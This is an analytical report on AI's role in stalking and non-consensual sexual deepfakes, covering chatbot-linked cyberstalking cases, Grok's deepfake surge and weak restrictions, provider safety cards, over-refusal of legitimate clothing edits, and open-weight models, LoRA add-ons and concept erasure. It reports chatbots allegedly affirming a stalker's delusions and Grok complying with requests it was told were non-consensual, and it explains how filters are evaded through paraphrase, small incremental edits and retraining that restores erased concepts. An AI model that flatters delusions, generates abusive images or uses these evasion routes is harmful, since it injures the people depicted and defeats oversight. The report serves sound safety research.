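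Dadig pleaded guilty to 11 of the 14 counts in March 2026, according to the Justice Department's *Whitehall Borough Resident Pleads Guilty to 11 Counts of Cyberstalking* (2026). In October a judge sentenced him to nearly four years in prison, according to WPXI's *Convicted cyberstalker sentenced to years in prison for harassing women online* (2026). TribLive reported that his lawyer told the court Dadig had bipolar disorder, was severely ill at the time, and had been hospitalized three times that autumn. It is hard to tell how much the chatbot contributed. Dadig might have behaved the same way without it, or its replies might have affected him more because he was ill.

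### A victim's lawsuit against OpenAI

The most detailed account of a chatbot's part in stalking comes from a victim's lawsuit, and no court has yet tested it. A San Francisco woman, suing as Jane Doe, filed the case against OpenAI in April 2026 (Edelson PC, *Complaint*, 2026). Her former boyfriend, a 53-year-old entrepreneur, had come to believe that he had invented a cure for sleep apnoea and that powerful people were watching him. Doe alleges that GPT-4o, the ChatGPT model he used, repeatedly confirmed these beliefs. When she urged him to see a mental health professional, he replied that ChatGPT had scored him "a level 10 in sanity".

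After she ended the relationship, he used the chatbot to produce dozens of reports about her in the style of clinical assessments. One scored his integrity at 96% and hers at 26%. Another included a note about a nonexistent citation style, which made it look more scholarly. Doe says he distributed such reports to humiliate and isolate her, and that the harassment reached her elderly parents, friends and professional contacts. A former partner could write a spiteful letter without AI, but these reports had scores, headings and professional vocabulary, so an employer or relative might take them for an expert's opinion.

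Her case against OpenAI rests mainly on what the company knew. She alleges that in August 2025 an automated system flagged the man's account for activity related to mass-casualty weapons and deactivated it. The next day an employee reviewed and restored the account, which contained a conversation titled "Violence list expansion" and the names of people he was targeting. In November Doe reported him to OpenAI as her stalker. The company called her report "extremely serious and troubling" and promised to act, but Doe says it did nothing. Police arrested him in January 2026, and prosecutors charged him with assault with a deadly weapon and making bomb threats. A court then found him unfit to stand trial.

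Doe has not seen the chat logs. Her lawyers worked from the reports he sent her, his descriptions of his conversations, and emails to OpenAI on which he copied her. These sources show ChatGPT's worst responses, because a man trying to prove he is right will pass on the replies that agree with him. They can't show how often it disagreed with him or suggested that he get help.

On 13 April, a judge ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account suspended until a hearing on 6 May, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). OpenAI says it has kept improving ChatGPT's replies in "sensitive moments" with the help of mental health clinicians, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT*.

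### What a chatbot would have to refuse

There is little systematic testing of how chatbots answer a stalker's requests. Court cases can't fill the gap because they record what a chatbot produced but rarely what it refused to produce.

A refusal rate would cover only the most blatant stalking requests, such as one for help frightening a named woman. Dadig asked for advice on meeting women, and Doe's former boyfriend asked for an analysis of a break-up. Millions of people ask for the same things with no bad intentions, so a chatbot could not reasonably refuse them all. A better test would spread warning signs over weeks of conversation, for example a protection order, then a mention of waiting outside a woman's workplace, then a request for help with a letter to her employer. It would measure whether the model noticed the pattern and how often it wrongly accused harmless users of stalking.

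Providers can also review and ban accounts. OpenAI said in August 2025 that when users appear to be planning to harm others, it sends their conversations to human reviewers, who can ban the accounts. If the reviewers see an imminent threat of serious physical harm, the company may tell the police. It didn't promise to warn the person at risk. Doe is asking the court to order such warnings, among other things.

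Warning the target would be difficult in practice because the company can't identify or reach her from a name in a chat log, and many violent remarks about an ex are fiction or passing anger. These problems are much smaller once the target has written to the company herself, as Doe did, because the company then has her name, contact details and account of what is happening, and only needs to compare them with the logs.

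A suspension is also limited because it applies to one account at one company, and a user who wants a flattering chatbot can find another. It would probably have hindered Doe's former boyfriend more than Strahler, because the former boyfriend had built up what he called thousands of hours of input with ChatGPT.

### Why prosecutions can't give a rate

No national survey of stalking appears to have measured how often stalkers use AI. The US Bureau of Justice Statistics estimated that 3.4 million people aged 16 or over (1.3%) were victims of stalking in 2019. Its questions covered unwanted messages, electronic tracking and the posting of personal information, but the survey predates the AI tools used in these cases.

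The four or five known prosecutions can't show how common AI-assisted stalking is. If stalking is still about as common as in 2019 and AI plays a part in one case in 100, it affects about 34,000 American victims a year. If AI plays a part in one case in 10,000, it affects about 340. Either figure is compatible with so few prosecutions. The prosecutions are also an unusual sample, because federal prosecutors take the worst cases and have good reason to mention AI in press releases, since it attracts attention.

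Most uses of AI also leave no trace that the victim can see. A threatening message looks the same whether the stalker or a chatbot wrote it, and Doe knew about the chatbot only because her former boyfriend was proud of it. Kolina Koltai of the investigative group Bellingcat says in Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* that investigators can rarely tell which service an offender used without his devices or browsing history. A survey could ask victims about fake images and impersonating accounts, but it would undercount other uses of AI.

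### More stalkers, or more capable ones

AI could increase the number of people who stalk or what each stalker can do, and the cases give better evidence for the second. Strahler could make explicit videos of women he knew, which would once have taken skill and time. Florence could have a chatbot talk to strangers while he slept. Both also did a great deal without AI, as did others. Prosecutors said Percy Bryant called his victim about 600 times in one week, according to KIRO 7's *Man sentenced to 80 months in cyberstalking case made 600 harassing calls* (2026).

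| What AI can contribute | Where it appears in these cases | How stalkers did something similar without it |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated images | Strahler, Florence | Florence circulated images of a victim's face on other bodies by about 2010 |
| Impersonation by chatbot | Florence | Florence opened false accounts and placed an advertisement in a victim's name |
| Impersonation by cloned voice | None | Not applicable |
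| Messages in bulk | None | Bryant made about 600 calls in a week |
| Help in finding a person | None | Florence set alerts for changes to victims' public details |
| Encouragement | Dadig; Doe's former boyfriend (alleged) | Not documented here |

The evidence that AI creates new stalkers is thinner. Chatbots might encourage people to stalk, but both men whose chatbots allegedly encouraged them were seriously ill, and Doe's main claim is that ChatGPT deepened a fixation. AI might also create stalkers by making harassment easier. Matthew Faranda-Diedrich, a lawyer who handles cases of deepfaked nudes, told the same radio report that he had never seen such a case two years earlier and now has five or six at any time. In most of them, both the victim and the offender are aged 14 to 16. Some of those teenagers would probably never have done anything like it with photo-editing software. However,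 a lawyer's caseload also grows with his reputation, and a teenager who makes one image isn't necessarily a stalker. The Justice Department's *Montezuma Man Sentenced to 15 Years in Federal Prison* (2026) shows how making such images and stalking can overlap. Jack Erselius, aged 20, was sentenced for 11 counts of cyberstalking and for receiving child pornography, and he had made or obtained computer-generated sexual images of 13 minors.

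Even a good survey of victims would struggle to distinguish a rise in the number of stalkers from a rise in the number of victims per stalker. A hundred stalkers with two victims each produce as many victims as 200 with one each, and a victim seldom knows whether there are others. Police learned of some of Strahler's victims only from his phone, and the search of Florence's devices revealed at least six more victims. Researchers would need to survey offenders about when they first stalked someone, how many people they have stalked and which tools they used.

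## Refusals and filters in hosted image generators

The provider of a hosted image generator can read the prompt, examine any photograph the user uploads, train the chatbot to decline, inspect the finished image before the user gets it, review the whole conversation and ban the account. None of these measures can establish whether the person in the photograph consented, so providers have to guess from other signs.

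### What each check can and can't detect

The simplest check on a prompt looks for forbidden words. According to the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), xAI's safeguards included classifiers (programs that sort content into categories) that looked for key words such as "child". Word lists fail when users describe the same thing in other words, and X and xAI blamed the surge of sexual images from Grok in late December 2025 on users who did this. But AI Forensics, a European non-profit, collected 50,000 requests to Grok for *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) and found that plainly worded ones were enough to produce such images.

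A language model handles paraphrased requests better than a keyword filter does. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, which covers the model's risks and test results, describes using a language model to judge each request before it reaches the image generator. The text of a request still doesn't show who is in the photograph, so a request to change someone's outfit could be ordinary work for a clothes shop or abuse of a classmate.

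Checks on uploaded photographs supply some of the missing information. OpenAI blocks some pictures outright and also analyses the picture and the prompt together, to catch edits that look harmful only in combination. Its April 2026 system card, *ChatGPT Images 2.0*, described separate checks on text, uploads and generated images. Software can often recognise a famous face, but it has nothing to compare a private person's face with, and it can't tell whether the user is the person in the picture. Human annotators can have trouble too. Three who labelled the same Grok conversations for Fontana and colleagues sometimes disagreed about whether a picture showed a real person, or whether the original and edited versions showed the same one.

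The provider's rules determine what these checks must detect. If the rules ban all nudity, the checks only have to detect nudity. Musk wanted Grok to allow some nudity of "imaginary adult humans", according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*, so Grok's filters also had to distinguish real people from imaginary ones.

A chatbot trained to refuse harmful requests can take into account what the user says about a picture's purpose. This helps when someone admits that the target hasn't consented or that the picture is meant to humiliate her, but most offenders have no reason to mention either.

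Classifiers that check the finished image work regardless of how the user phrased the request. They are good at detecting nudity but weaker on pictures that sexualise someone who is still dressed, partly because people disagree about what counts as sexualised. Fontana's annotators also differed over whether some images were intimate.

A safeguard that reviews the whole conversation can compare the latest image with the original photograph and consider earlier messages, but it misses anything the user does elsewhere. By June 2026, five months after the surge of images on X, xAI had only begun developing and testing a check that considers the context of prompts.

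Bans draw on a longer record than other safeguards because an account's history can cover many conversations. They can't prevent a first offence, and a banned user may open another account. X says it suspended users for repeated or egregious violations and reported some to the police. In July 2026, xAI also sued one Grok user (Moon, 2026, *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*).

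Several imperfect checks can add up to a strong one, but only if they fail on different requests. If three checks each miss 10% of abusive requests and their failures are unrelated, 0.1% of them get past all three. If they all miss the same 10%, the second and third checks add nothing. Real systems fall between these two cases, because an innocently worded request will often produce a picture that looks fairly innocent too.

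### What providers report

OpenAI tested its generators on prompts it had written to produce forbidden images. For prompts in the "sexual" category, it reported these results:

| System | Safe image | Blocked | Unsafe image shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images 2.0 | 10.4% | 87.6% | 2.07% |
| Images 2.5, Flare version | 14.5% | 84.5% | 1.04% |
| Images 2.5, Sunburst version | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |

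The newest system appears to let through unsafe images at a quarter of the oldest system's rate, but the evidence is weak. OpenAI reports that none of these differences is statistically significant. All nine percentages fit a set of 193 prompts, which would mean that four, two and one unsafe images got through, from the oldest system to the newest. One failure in 193 prompts is compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 3%.

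OpenAI gives no separate figure for sexual images of real people, because its "sexual" category also covers invented people. It counts "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people" under "Other", together with religious satire and attempts to trick the system. In the "Other" category, 1.64% of prompts to Sunburst and 1.53% of prompts to Flare produced an unsafe image. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a card for the next version, Images 2.6.

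Even a low failure rate lets through many images when a generator handles many requests. If users sent three million requests as hard as OpenAI's test prompts, a failure rate of 0.52% would let through about 15,600 images.

Google publishes less information that outsiders can use. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* card describes its evaluations and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) in general terms. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, for a model that writes text, gives safety results as changes from the previous version, such as a 0.10% increase on one test, so readers can't work out the new score unless they know the earlier one. When the Canadian regulator asked xAI how many harmful deepfakes people had made in the separate Grok app, the company replied that it had no reliable way to tell.

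Independent testers have found much worse results, though on different prompts. *A Safety Report* gives safe rates of 52% for Google's Nano Banana Pro and 40% for ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 on a general benchmark. Both did worst on violent and disturbing content, so the overall rates are weak evidence of how they handle sexual deepfakes. Google's system often rewrites a risky prompt and returns a milder picture, while Seedream either blocks the request or lets it through. A milder picture is neither a refusal nor compliance, so researchers could reasonably report different refusal rates for the same system.

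### The surge on X

X users have been able to ask the public Grok account to edit photographs since about April 2025. On 23 and 24 December X added a button for editing any image on the site, including other people's, and on 31 December Elon Musk posted a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports 311,762 images from the Grok account in the nine days before Musk's post and more than 4.4 million in the nine days that began with it. The editing model was months old and the button was available for most of the earlier period, so publicity probably explains more of the fourteenfold rise than any new ability. Grok's refusals were presumably just as weak in the autumn, when far fewer people were requesting edits.

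For *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026), the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok posted between 29 December and 8 January. Its software classed 12,995 of them (65%) as sexualised, which implies about three million in total. It also identified 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children, or roughly 23,000 when scaled up. Sampling error alone means that last figure could be between about 19,000 and 28,000.

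Not all of the three million are sexual deepfakes, because the group counted any photorealistic person in underwear or swimwear. It didn't examine the prompts or the original photographs, so some of the people may have been invented, some may have consented, and some may already have been wearing a bikini. Conger and colleagues at *The New York Times* used a more cautious method and counted only sexualised images of women, which they estimated were in at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million. They couldn't establish consent either.

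### The restrictions on X

X and xAI began investigating on 28 December but did not introduce technical restrictions until 8 January. According to xAI, on that day it blocked the public account from answering requests for sexual deepfakes and limited its image tools to paying subscribers, though most reports date the paywall to 9 January. On 14 January X announced that nobody, including subscribers, could use the account to edit real people into revealing clothing. Kapoor (2026) reported in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* that X also blocked users from generating pictures of real people in bikinis or underwear in countries where that is illegal.

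AI Forensics has the best before-and-after figures for the public account. In its sample of 20,000 images from 25 December to 1 January, 53% showed people in minimal attire. By 13 and 14 January the share had fallen below 10%. Most of the fall came before the announcement of 14 January, which suggests that the announcement had little to do with it.

It is harder to say which of the earlier measures worked. The block and the paywall arrived together, interest in such requests may have been fading anyway, and Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok. A paywall alone reduces the number of images, and Conger and colleagues report that this one did so significantly. But it would lower the share of sexual images only if free users requested them more often than subscribers did. Subscribers made 22% of the images before the paywall and virtually all of them afterwards. If only 10% of subscribers'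 earlier images had shown people in minimal attire, about 65% of free users' images must have done so to produce the overall 53%. Such a large gap is possible, but the block probably also helped reduce the share.

X told Canada's Privacy Commissioner in March that "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" had fallen by about half. The Commissioner pointed out that it was unclear what total had been halved.

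### What still got through

Fontana and colleagues measured what Grok's public account produced after these restrictions. X had declined their formal request for data, so they used ten accounts to open Grok's public replies page at random times and saved the conversations they found. Between 19 February and 27 March 2026 they collected 2,039,067 conversations. Grok had made an image in 51,477 of them, and the images were still available in 50,041.

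A model that can read both text and images flagged 2,643 of these conversations in which a user asked for a sexual image of a real person and Grok complied. To limit how many people had to see the images, a single human annotator checked every flagged conversation, and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the analysable conversations. The share is 2.94% without the 57 in which the user claimed to be the person in the picture. The abuse was spread over the whole period, at a low single-digit percentage of conversations on most days and slightly above 6% on one.

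The 3.05% is a share of the images Grok produced, not a compliance rate, because the sample leaves out abusive requests that Grok refused. If Grok had refused another 1,526 such requests, its compliance rate would be 50%, and if it had refused 15,000, the rate would be about 9%. The share of images would be 3.05% in both cases. That share would also fall if users requested more harmless images, even if Grok treated abusive requests the same way. The two million conversations probably include Grok's written refusals, but a request it ignored would have left no reply to collect.

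The 3.05% is probably too low even as a share of images. The annotator reviewed only flagged conversations, and apart from a small validation sample, nobody checked the other 47,398 for missed cases. If 1% of those were missed cases, they would add 474, bringing the total to about 2,000 and the share to 4%.

Fontana and colleagues think they missed few cases because the software found about 98% of the true ones in their validation sample. But they drew half of that sample from flagged conversations, whereas in the full data unflagged conversations outnumber flagged ones by 18 to one. That 98% implies the software missed one case in the sample, or about 1% of the unflagged conversations. With so small a sample, the true rate among unflagged conversations could also be 5%, in which case true cases would make up nearly 8% of all conversations.

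In 85.9% of the confirmed conversations the user targeted one person. The software classed 80.9% of all targets as feminine-presenting and the rest as masculine-presenting. It also sorted them by public role:

| Type of target | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Content creators | 458 | 25.1% |
| Celebrities | 436 | 23.9% |
| Private individuals | 414 | 22.7% |
| Other | 304 | 16.7% |
| Adult content creators | 113 | 6.2% |
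| Politicians | 97 | 5.3% |

When two annotators checked 200 of these roles, only 52% were right, and most errors were among private individuals, content creators and "other". Fontana and colleagues treat the share of private individuals as a minimum because some people in the other categories may be private too, but some people labelled private may not be. The table does show that many targets weren't famous, so recognising celebrities' faces would not have protected them.

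A small group of users accounted for most of the confirmed cases. Of the 19,998 people who had Grok make a picture, 839 had at least one confirmed case and 170 had more than one. Those 170 accounted for 857 cases, or 56.2% of the total, and the nine most active users accounted for 309.

A perfect ban after each user's first case would have prevented at most 687 of the 1,526 recorded cases, or 45%, because the other 839 were first cases. That assumes no banned user came back with a new account. But the researchers saw only some of Grok's conversations, so many users with one recorded case had probably made others, and a ban would then have prevented a larger share. Bans are a useful addition to filters, but they can't prevent a user's first case.

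### The separate app

The restrictions had much less effect on images made in private. xAI also offers Grok as a private chatbot inside X and as a separate app and website, where nobody else sees a picture unless the user shares it. When the paywall went up on X, the separate app still made pictures without a subscription, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). xAI told the Canadian regulator that it extended its block to the app and website on 14 January. Three sets of later observations suggest that the block was weak or incomplete.

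Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* describes the only controlled tests. Nine reporters, six men and three women, gave the chatbot fully clothed photographs of themselves and each other and asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions. They told it that the person in the picture was a friend, colleague or stranger who hadn't agreed. According to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*, a fuller version of the story, Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%) between 14 and 16 January. In 31 of those 45 cases the reporters had warned it that the subject was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 that the pictures would be used to degrade the person. On 27 and 28 January it complied with 29 of 43 requests (67%).

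The drop from 82% to 67% may be due to chance. Samples this small would show a gap that large about one time in ten even if nothing had changed. The second batch of prompts may also have differed from the first. Grok called the request inappropriate in only seven of the 24 failures. In other cases it gave no answer, showed a generic error or made pictures of someone else, so Reuters couldn't always tell whether a safeguard had worked.

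OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama declined every identical or nearly identical request, so refusing them was possible. The test was easy, though, because the reporters volunteered that the person hadn't consented, so it doesn't show how these chatbots treat a user who gives no reason. The reporters also never asked for full nudity or sex acts.

On 19 January AI Forensics analysed 2,000 user conversations with Grok, and the overwhelming majority contained nudity or sexual activity. Desmarais, in *Elon Musk’s Grok still being used to generate explicit images*, reports the same finding and adds that Grok declined when Euronews asked it for a sexual image the next day. That single request is much weaker evidence than Reuters' 98. The AI Forensics sample can't show what proportion of users were making sexual deepfakes, because outsiders can see only the private conversations that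 users choose to share, and xAI allowed sexual pictures of invented adults. It does show that explicit material was still easy to make, and AI Forensics reported some of it to the French authorities because the people looked like minors. Conger and colleagues likewise found that the app and website still let users make sexual content in private.

Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* (2026), published in late January or soon after, described Grok's safeguards as stopping the most obvious requests but still failing for pictures of men. IBTimes UK reports that *WIRED* found explicit Grok videos and sexual deepfakes of famous women still online months later.

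xAI has since tightened the app. It stopped free users from making pictures in the app's main image tool, and it says that it has improved its detection of requests to remove or change clothing. In June the Privacy Commissioner concluded that xAI and X had not shown that their safeguards worked, and recommended that they suspend the image generator until they could. They refused, but agreed to annual independent audits and quarterly reports with statistics. Neither company has yet published figures that would settle the matter, and two state attorneys general sued Musk's companies over the images in November, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026).

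Far fewer sexual images appeared on X after the restrictions, but they did not stop. In the app, the restrictions made little visible difference in January, and nobody outside the company knows how well the later ones work. The restrictions on X probably still helped, because publishing a picture from the app takes a separate step. But outsiders can count pictures only on X, so part of the apparent improvement may be abuse that has moved to the app.

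### Why small edits get past a check on a single prompt

A filter that checks each request separately can rate every one correctly and still let a user arrive at a sexual image. Suppose it rates how much a request sexualises the current picture, from 0 to 10, and blocks anything rated 4 or above. Three requests rated 3 would all pass, although together they add up to 9. Fontana and colleagues recommend reviewing the whole conversation, which would rate the total change from the original photograph.

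The study's data partly support the idea that small edits are the main problem. Three quarters of the confirmed conversations combined at least two kinds of change, such as a new outfit and a new pose. However, each record covers only one request and its immediate context, so the study can't show how often users built up an image through a long series of requests. In 42.2% of the cases, the user explicitly asked to remove clothing or expose more of the body, and a check on the prompt alone ought to catch most of those. Grok was failing at the easy cases as well as the hard ones, so better prompt checks were a more urgent fix than better review of conversations.

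One of Reuters' tests illustrates the same point. Partway through, a reporter told Grok that the man in the photograph had seen the pictures and was crying, and Grok kept making them. The reporter had told Grok about the harm, so it didn't need to infer it by adding up subtle changes.

### Wrongful refusals

Stricter filters also block legitimate requests. On Google's developer forum, one contributor to the thread *Nano Banana Pro* complains that prompts with ordinary words for swimwear and lingerie often fail, which makes the generator useless for advertising those clothes. In *Possible regression in IMAGE_SAFETY filtering for Nano Banana Pro*, users report that the generator blocks sleepwear, and one was building a tool that lets shoppers see clothes on themselves. The writer of *Detailed Feedback on Gemini 3 Pro* says the system flagged attempts to improve their own photographs as deepfakes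 or sexual content. These few complaints don't show how common the problem is, but the affected uses are the ones most similar to the abuse because they involve a photograph of a real person and a change of clothes.

Even a fairly accurate filter can block more legitimate requests than abusive ones, because most requests are legitimate. Fontana's data include about 48,500 image conversations without a confirmed case and 1,526 with one. A filter that caught 95% of the abusive requests and wrongly blocked 5% of the others would stop about 1,450 abusive requests and about 2,430 legitimate ones, so more than 60% of the requests it blocked would be legitimate. If it wrongly blocked only 1% of legitimate requests, the number of wrongful refusals would fall to about 485.

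Blocking some legitimate images may still be justified. A shop that can't make a swimwear picture can hire a photographer or use another program, but the target of a sexual deepfake has no similar way around the harm. A provider can also limit the strict rule to edits of uploaded photographs of people, which would leave most users unaffected. The rule is a greater burden on people whose work or art depends on sexual images of themselves, such as adult performers, because the provider can't easily verify that they are who they claim to be.

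Published tests rarely measure both how often a system allows prohibited requests and how often it refuses harmless ones. OpenAI tested only prompts it had designed to break its rules, so its results don't show how often the system refuses harmless requests. Google tracks unjustified refusals for Gemini 3.1 Pro and says they remain low.

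## Downloadable models and protected photographs

The checks on hosted generators don't apply to an open-weight model running on an offender's own computer. When Stability AI released Stable Diffusion in August 2022, it included a filter for sexual images, but the filter was separate from the model and users could switch it off. Licence terms that forbid abuse don't help much, because the company can't see who breaks them. The remaining safeguards act on the model before its release, on the sites that distribute it, or on the photographs that offenders edit with it.

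### Add-on models of one person

A general model can't draw a private person on request, because its training data contain few or no captioned pictures of her. An offender can get round this by training the model further on photographs of her. The usual method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the model's own numbers unchanged and trains a small add-on. Where the original model uses a large table of numbers W, the adapted model uses W + BA, and B and A are much smaller tables. If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it holds a million numbers, while B with eight columns and A with eight rows hold only 16,000 between them. The add-on therefore takes little computing power to train and is easy to share, and anyone with the original model can load it.

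*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a site where people share image models. Of these, 80% were LoRA add-ons. They are apparently the models behind SWGfL's figure of nearly 15 million downloads, and the 100 most popular accounted for about 10% of the downloads. They came from 2,804 users, one of whom had uploaded 975. The researchers also labelled a smaller set of 2,083 deepfake models by hand and found that 96% showed women. The term "Celebrity" was used loosely, since one of the women had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

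The study can't show how many of these models people used for sexual images. Uploaders tagged 14.5% as "sexy" and 0.2% as "nude", but they had a reason to avoid explicit tags because Civitai banned sexual depictions of real people. Private individuals are probably underrepresented, because someone who uses a classmate's photos to train an add-on has little reason to publish it.

### Filtering the training data

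Models are bad at drawing things missing from their training data. Ding and colleagues write that DeepNude, a nudify app from 2019, could not produce images of men because its developer had trained it only on images of women. Developers can use this as a safeguard by removing sexual images from the training data.

Stability AI tried filtering sexual images out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues gave the same 4,703 prompts to versions 1.4 and 2.0 (*Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, 2023). A nudity detector found exposed body parts in 796 images from the older version and 417 from the newer one, so filtering roughly halved the number.

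The two versions differed much more in how people used them. According to *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025), Civitai hosted 37,075 sexual variants of Stable Diffusion 1 and only 186 of version 2. But the paper's ratios of sexual to other variants imply that non-sexual variants also fell, from about 76,000 to about 930. Most of the drop in sexual variants therefore reflects how few people adapted version 2 for any purpose. The sexual share of variants fell from about a third to a sixth.

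Filtering probably helped make the model unpopular. Reddit users complained that it was poor at nudity, celebrities and artists' styles, and they could keep using version 1. The next major version, SDXL, had 19,015 sexual variants, and Kamachee and colleagues infer that Stability AI had resumed training on sexual images. A developer that filters its training data may lose users to unfiltered models, including its own older ones.

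Models can combine things they learned separately, so child-safety organisations recommend removing children from any dataset that also contains adult sexual material. The most controlled test of filtering is *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025), which used a child wearing glasses as a harmless stand-in for the forbidden combination. It compared more than 20 automated ways of finding pictures of children. The best found 94%, which would leave millions in the largest datasets. Models trained on filtered data still produced the stand-in within 12 prompts with high probability, although the children looked at least six years older. Further training removed most of the remaining protection, and could reintroduce the missing concept even after perfect filtering.

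Having to try twelve prompts is a small obstacle when each takes seconds. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *r*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ. A filter that cuts *r* from 50% to 20% raises the number of attempts needed for a 95% chance of success from 5 to 14.

Filtering out images of children also made the models worse at generating ordinary pictures of playgrounds, and changed what they generated for "woman" and "mother". Creţu and colleagues chose to filter out children rather than sexual content partly because sexual conduct is harder to define, so a filter for it would probably make more mistakes.

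### Erasing a concept from a finished model

Filtering the training data means training a model from scratch, which took 150,000 hours of processor time for Stable Diffusion 2.0. Concept erasure takes much less computation because it alters a finished model with a little extra training, which was 1,000 updates in the work of Gandikota and colleagues.

At each step, a diffusion model predicts the noise it should remove from a partly finished picture. Call this prediction ε(x, c) when the prompt names the concept c, such as "nudity", and ε(x) when there is no prompt. The difference between the two is the direction in which the word pushes the picture. A frozen copy of the original model supplies both predictions, and the training target for the new model is

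ε(x) − η[ε(x, c) − ε(x)]

where η is a positive number that sets the strength of the erasure. Training reduces the gap between the new model's prediction for c and this target, so the word now pushes the picture away from nudity. To suppress nudity when a prompt doesn't mention it, the researchers altered the layers that don't depend directly on the text.

Gandikota and colleagues wrote that users could not circumvent the erasure even with access to the model's files, but later tests contradict this. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Erased but Recoverable*, erased the concept "gun" with several methods and then trained the models further on four photographs of a dog. With Gandikota's method, the share of gun prompts that produced a gun rose from 2% to 24%. Li's own method avoids changing the parts of the model that further training tends to preserve. With it, the share rose from 0% to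 6%, compared with 4% to 8% for an earlier method also designed to last. These percentages are consistent with a set of 50 prompts, and if so, the two methods ended one picture apart. Li's method did much better against prompts optimised to bring the concept back (16% against 56%).

Like the dog example, an add-on trained on ordinary photographs of a woman has nothing to do with nudity, yet it could weaken an erasure by accident. Deliberate retraining on the erased concept is a harder test, and Li and colleagues say that no method of this kind is guaranteed to withstand it. Kamachee and colleagues cite one method that resisted a limited amount of training on sexual images. Even a method that delays retraining for a long time protects less than it seems to, because one skilled user can restore the concept and share the result with everyone else.

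### What video-model developers do before release

Kamachee and colleagues studied ten popular families of open-weight video models. Wan, from the Chinese company Alibaba, dominated sexual uses. It accounted for 62% of search results for sexual models on Civitai and an archive of that site, against 41% of results for other models. These counts cover all sexual content, so they are only an indirect measure of abuse. The researchers also checked which safeguards each developer had described in its reports, its licence or an email:

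| Safeguard | Developers out of ten |
|---|---|
| Filtering sexual images out of the training data | 2 |
| Erasure or protection against retraining | 0 |
| Testing whether the model can produce sexual images | 2 |
| Releasing the model in stages | 0 |
| Licence terms against non-consensual intimate images | 5 |

Developers may have done more than they reported, and only one of the ten developers answered the researchers' questions. Two mentioned filtering, including Alibaba, which covered it in a single sentence. None reported testing what its model could do after further training, although retrained variants account for much of the abuse.

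Kamachee and colleagues argue that safeguards are useful even when unprotected models are already available, because small obstacles still deter casual offenders, many of whom are teenagers. They compare this with online piracy. One study they cite found that removing pirate links from search results raised legal sales by 11% to 14%. The comparison is imperfect, because would-be pirates could buy the same film legally, whereas a deterred offender's easiest alternative may be an older model. Safeguards on new models would still keep the most realistic ones out of reach, but only if every leading developer adopts them, since offenders need just one unprotected model.

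### Hosting sites and the forums around them

At the time of the Oxford study, the model-sharing site Hugging Face banned content published without the consent of the people shown, yet Hawkins and colleagues found nearly 200 deepfake models there. Civitai's rules covered sexual pictures of real people but not models that could make them, so uploaders could share such a model without breaking the rules if their sample pictures were not sexual. Civitai enforced its ban on realistic depictions of children much better. It reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child abuse material, and the researchers found no models designed for realistic pictures of minors.

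In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies and new laws, Civitai banned models of real people. Users then re-uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, where some stayed up for nearly five months despite removal requests.

In *It Takes a Forum*, Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) analysed 282,154 comments from a long-running series of 4chan threads and 78,308 Reddit posts and comments, all posted between 9 June and 21 November 2025. On 4chan, three quarters of requests for resources were for tools that let people make images themselves. Guides linked from the threads led to 156 add-ons depicting 141 women and no men. Mentions of such resources rose briefly in July and August, which the researchers suggest may reflect users moving from Civitai. Their data collection began after the ban, so they could not compare this rise with earlier levels.

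The 4chan threads seem to have supplied skills more than finished pictures. Users asked others to make an image 17,702 times and received one only 62 times. Meanwhile, 71 named users who had started out in other roles later posted images of their own, and 40 of them had interacted before that with someone who shared tools or instructions. This doesn't show that the interactions led them to make images, because the study gives no comparable figure for users who never made any. The figures of 71 and 40 also cover only named users, who wrote 4% of the comments.

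If users can learn to train add-ons themselves, a hosting ban mostly makes more work for them. It probably helps famous women more than private ones, because add-ons depicting private women were already less likely to be on public sites. In these 4chan threads, users made 6,098 requests for celebrities and 190 for people they knew. Cui and colleagues found the reverse pattern on another part of the site.

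### Adding noise to photographs

Before posting photographs, people can also try to make them hard to edit. Software changes the pixels slightly to disrupt an editing model as much as possible, while keeping each change within a fixed limit so that the picture looks almost the same to a person. It calculates how changing each pixel would affect the model's output, moves every pixel slightly in the most damaging direction, trims any change that exceeds the limit, and repeats these steps hundreds of times.

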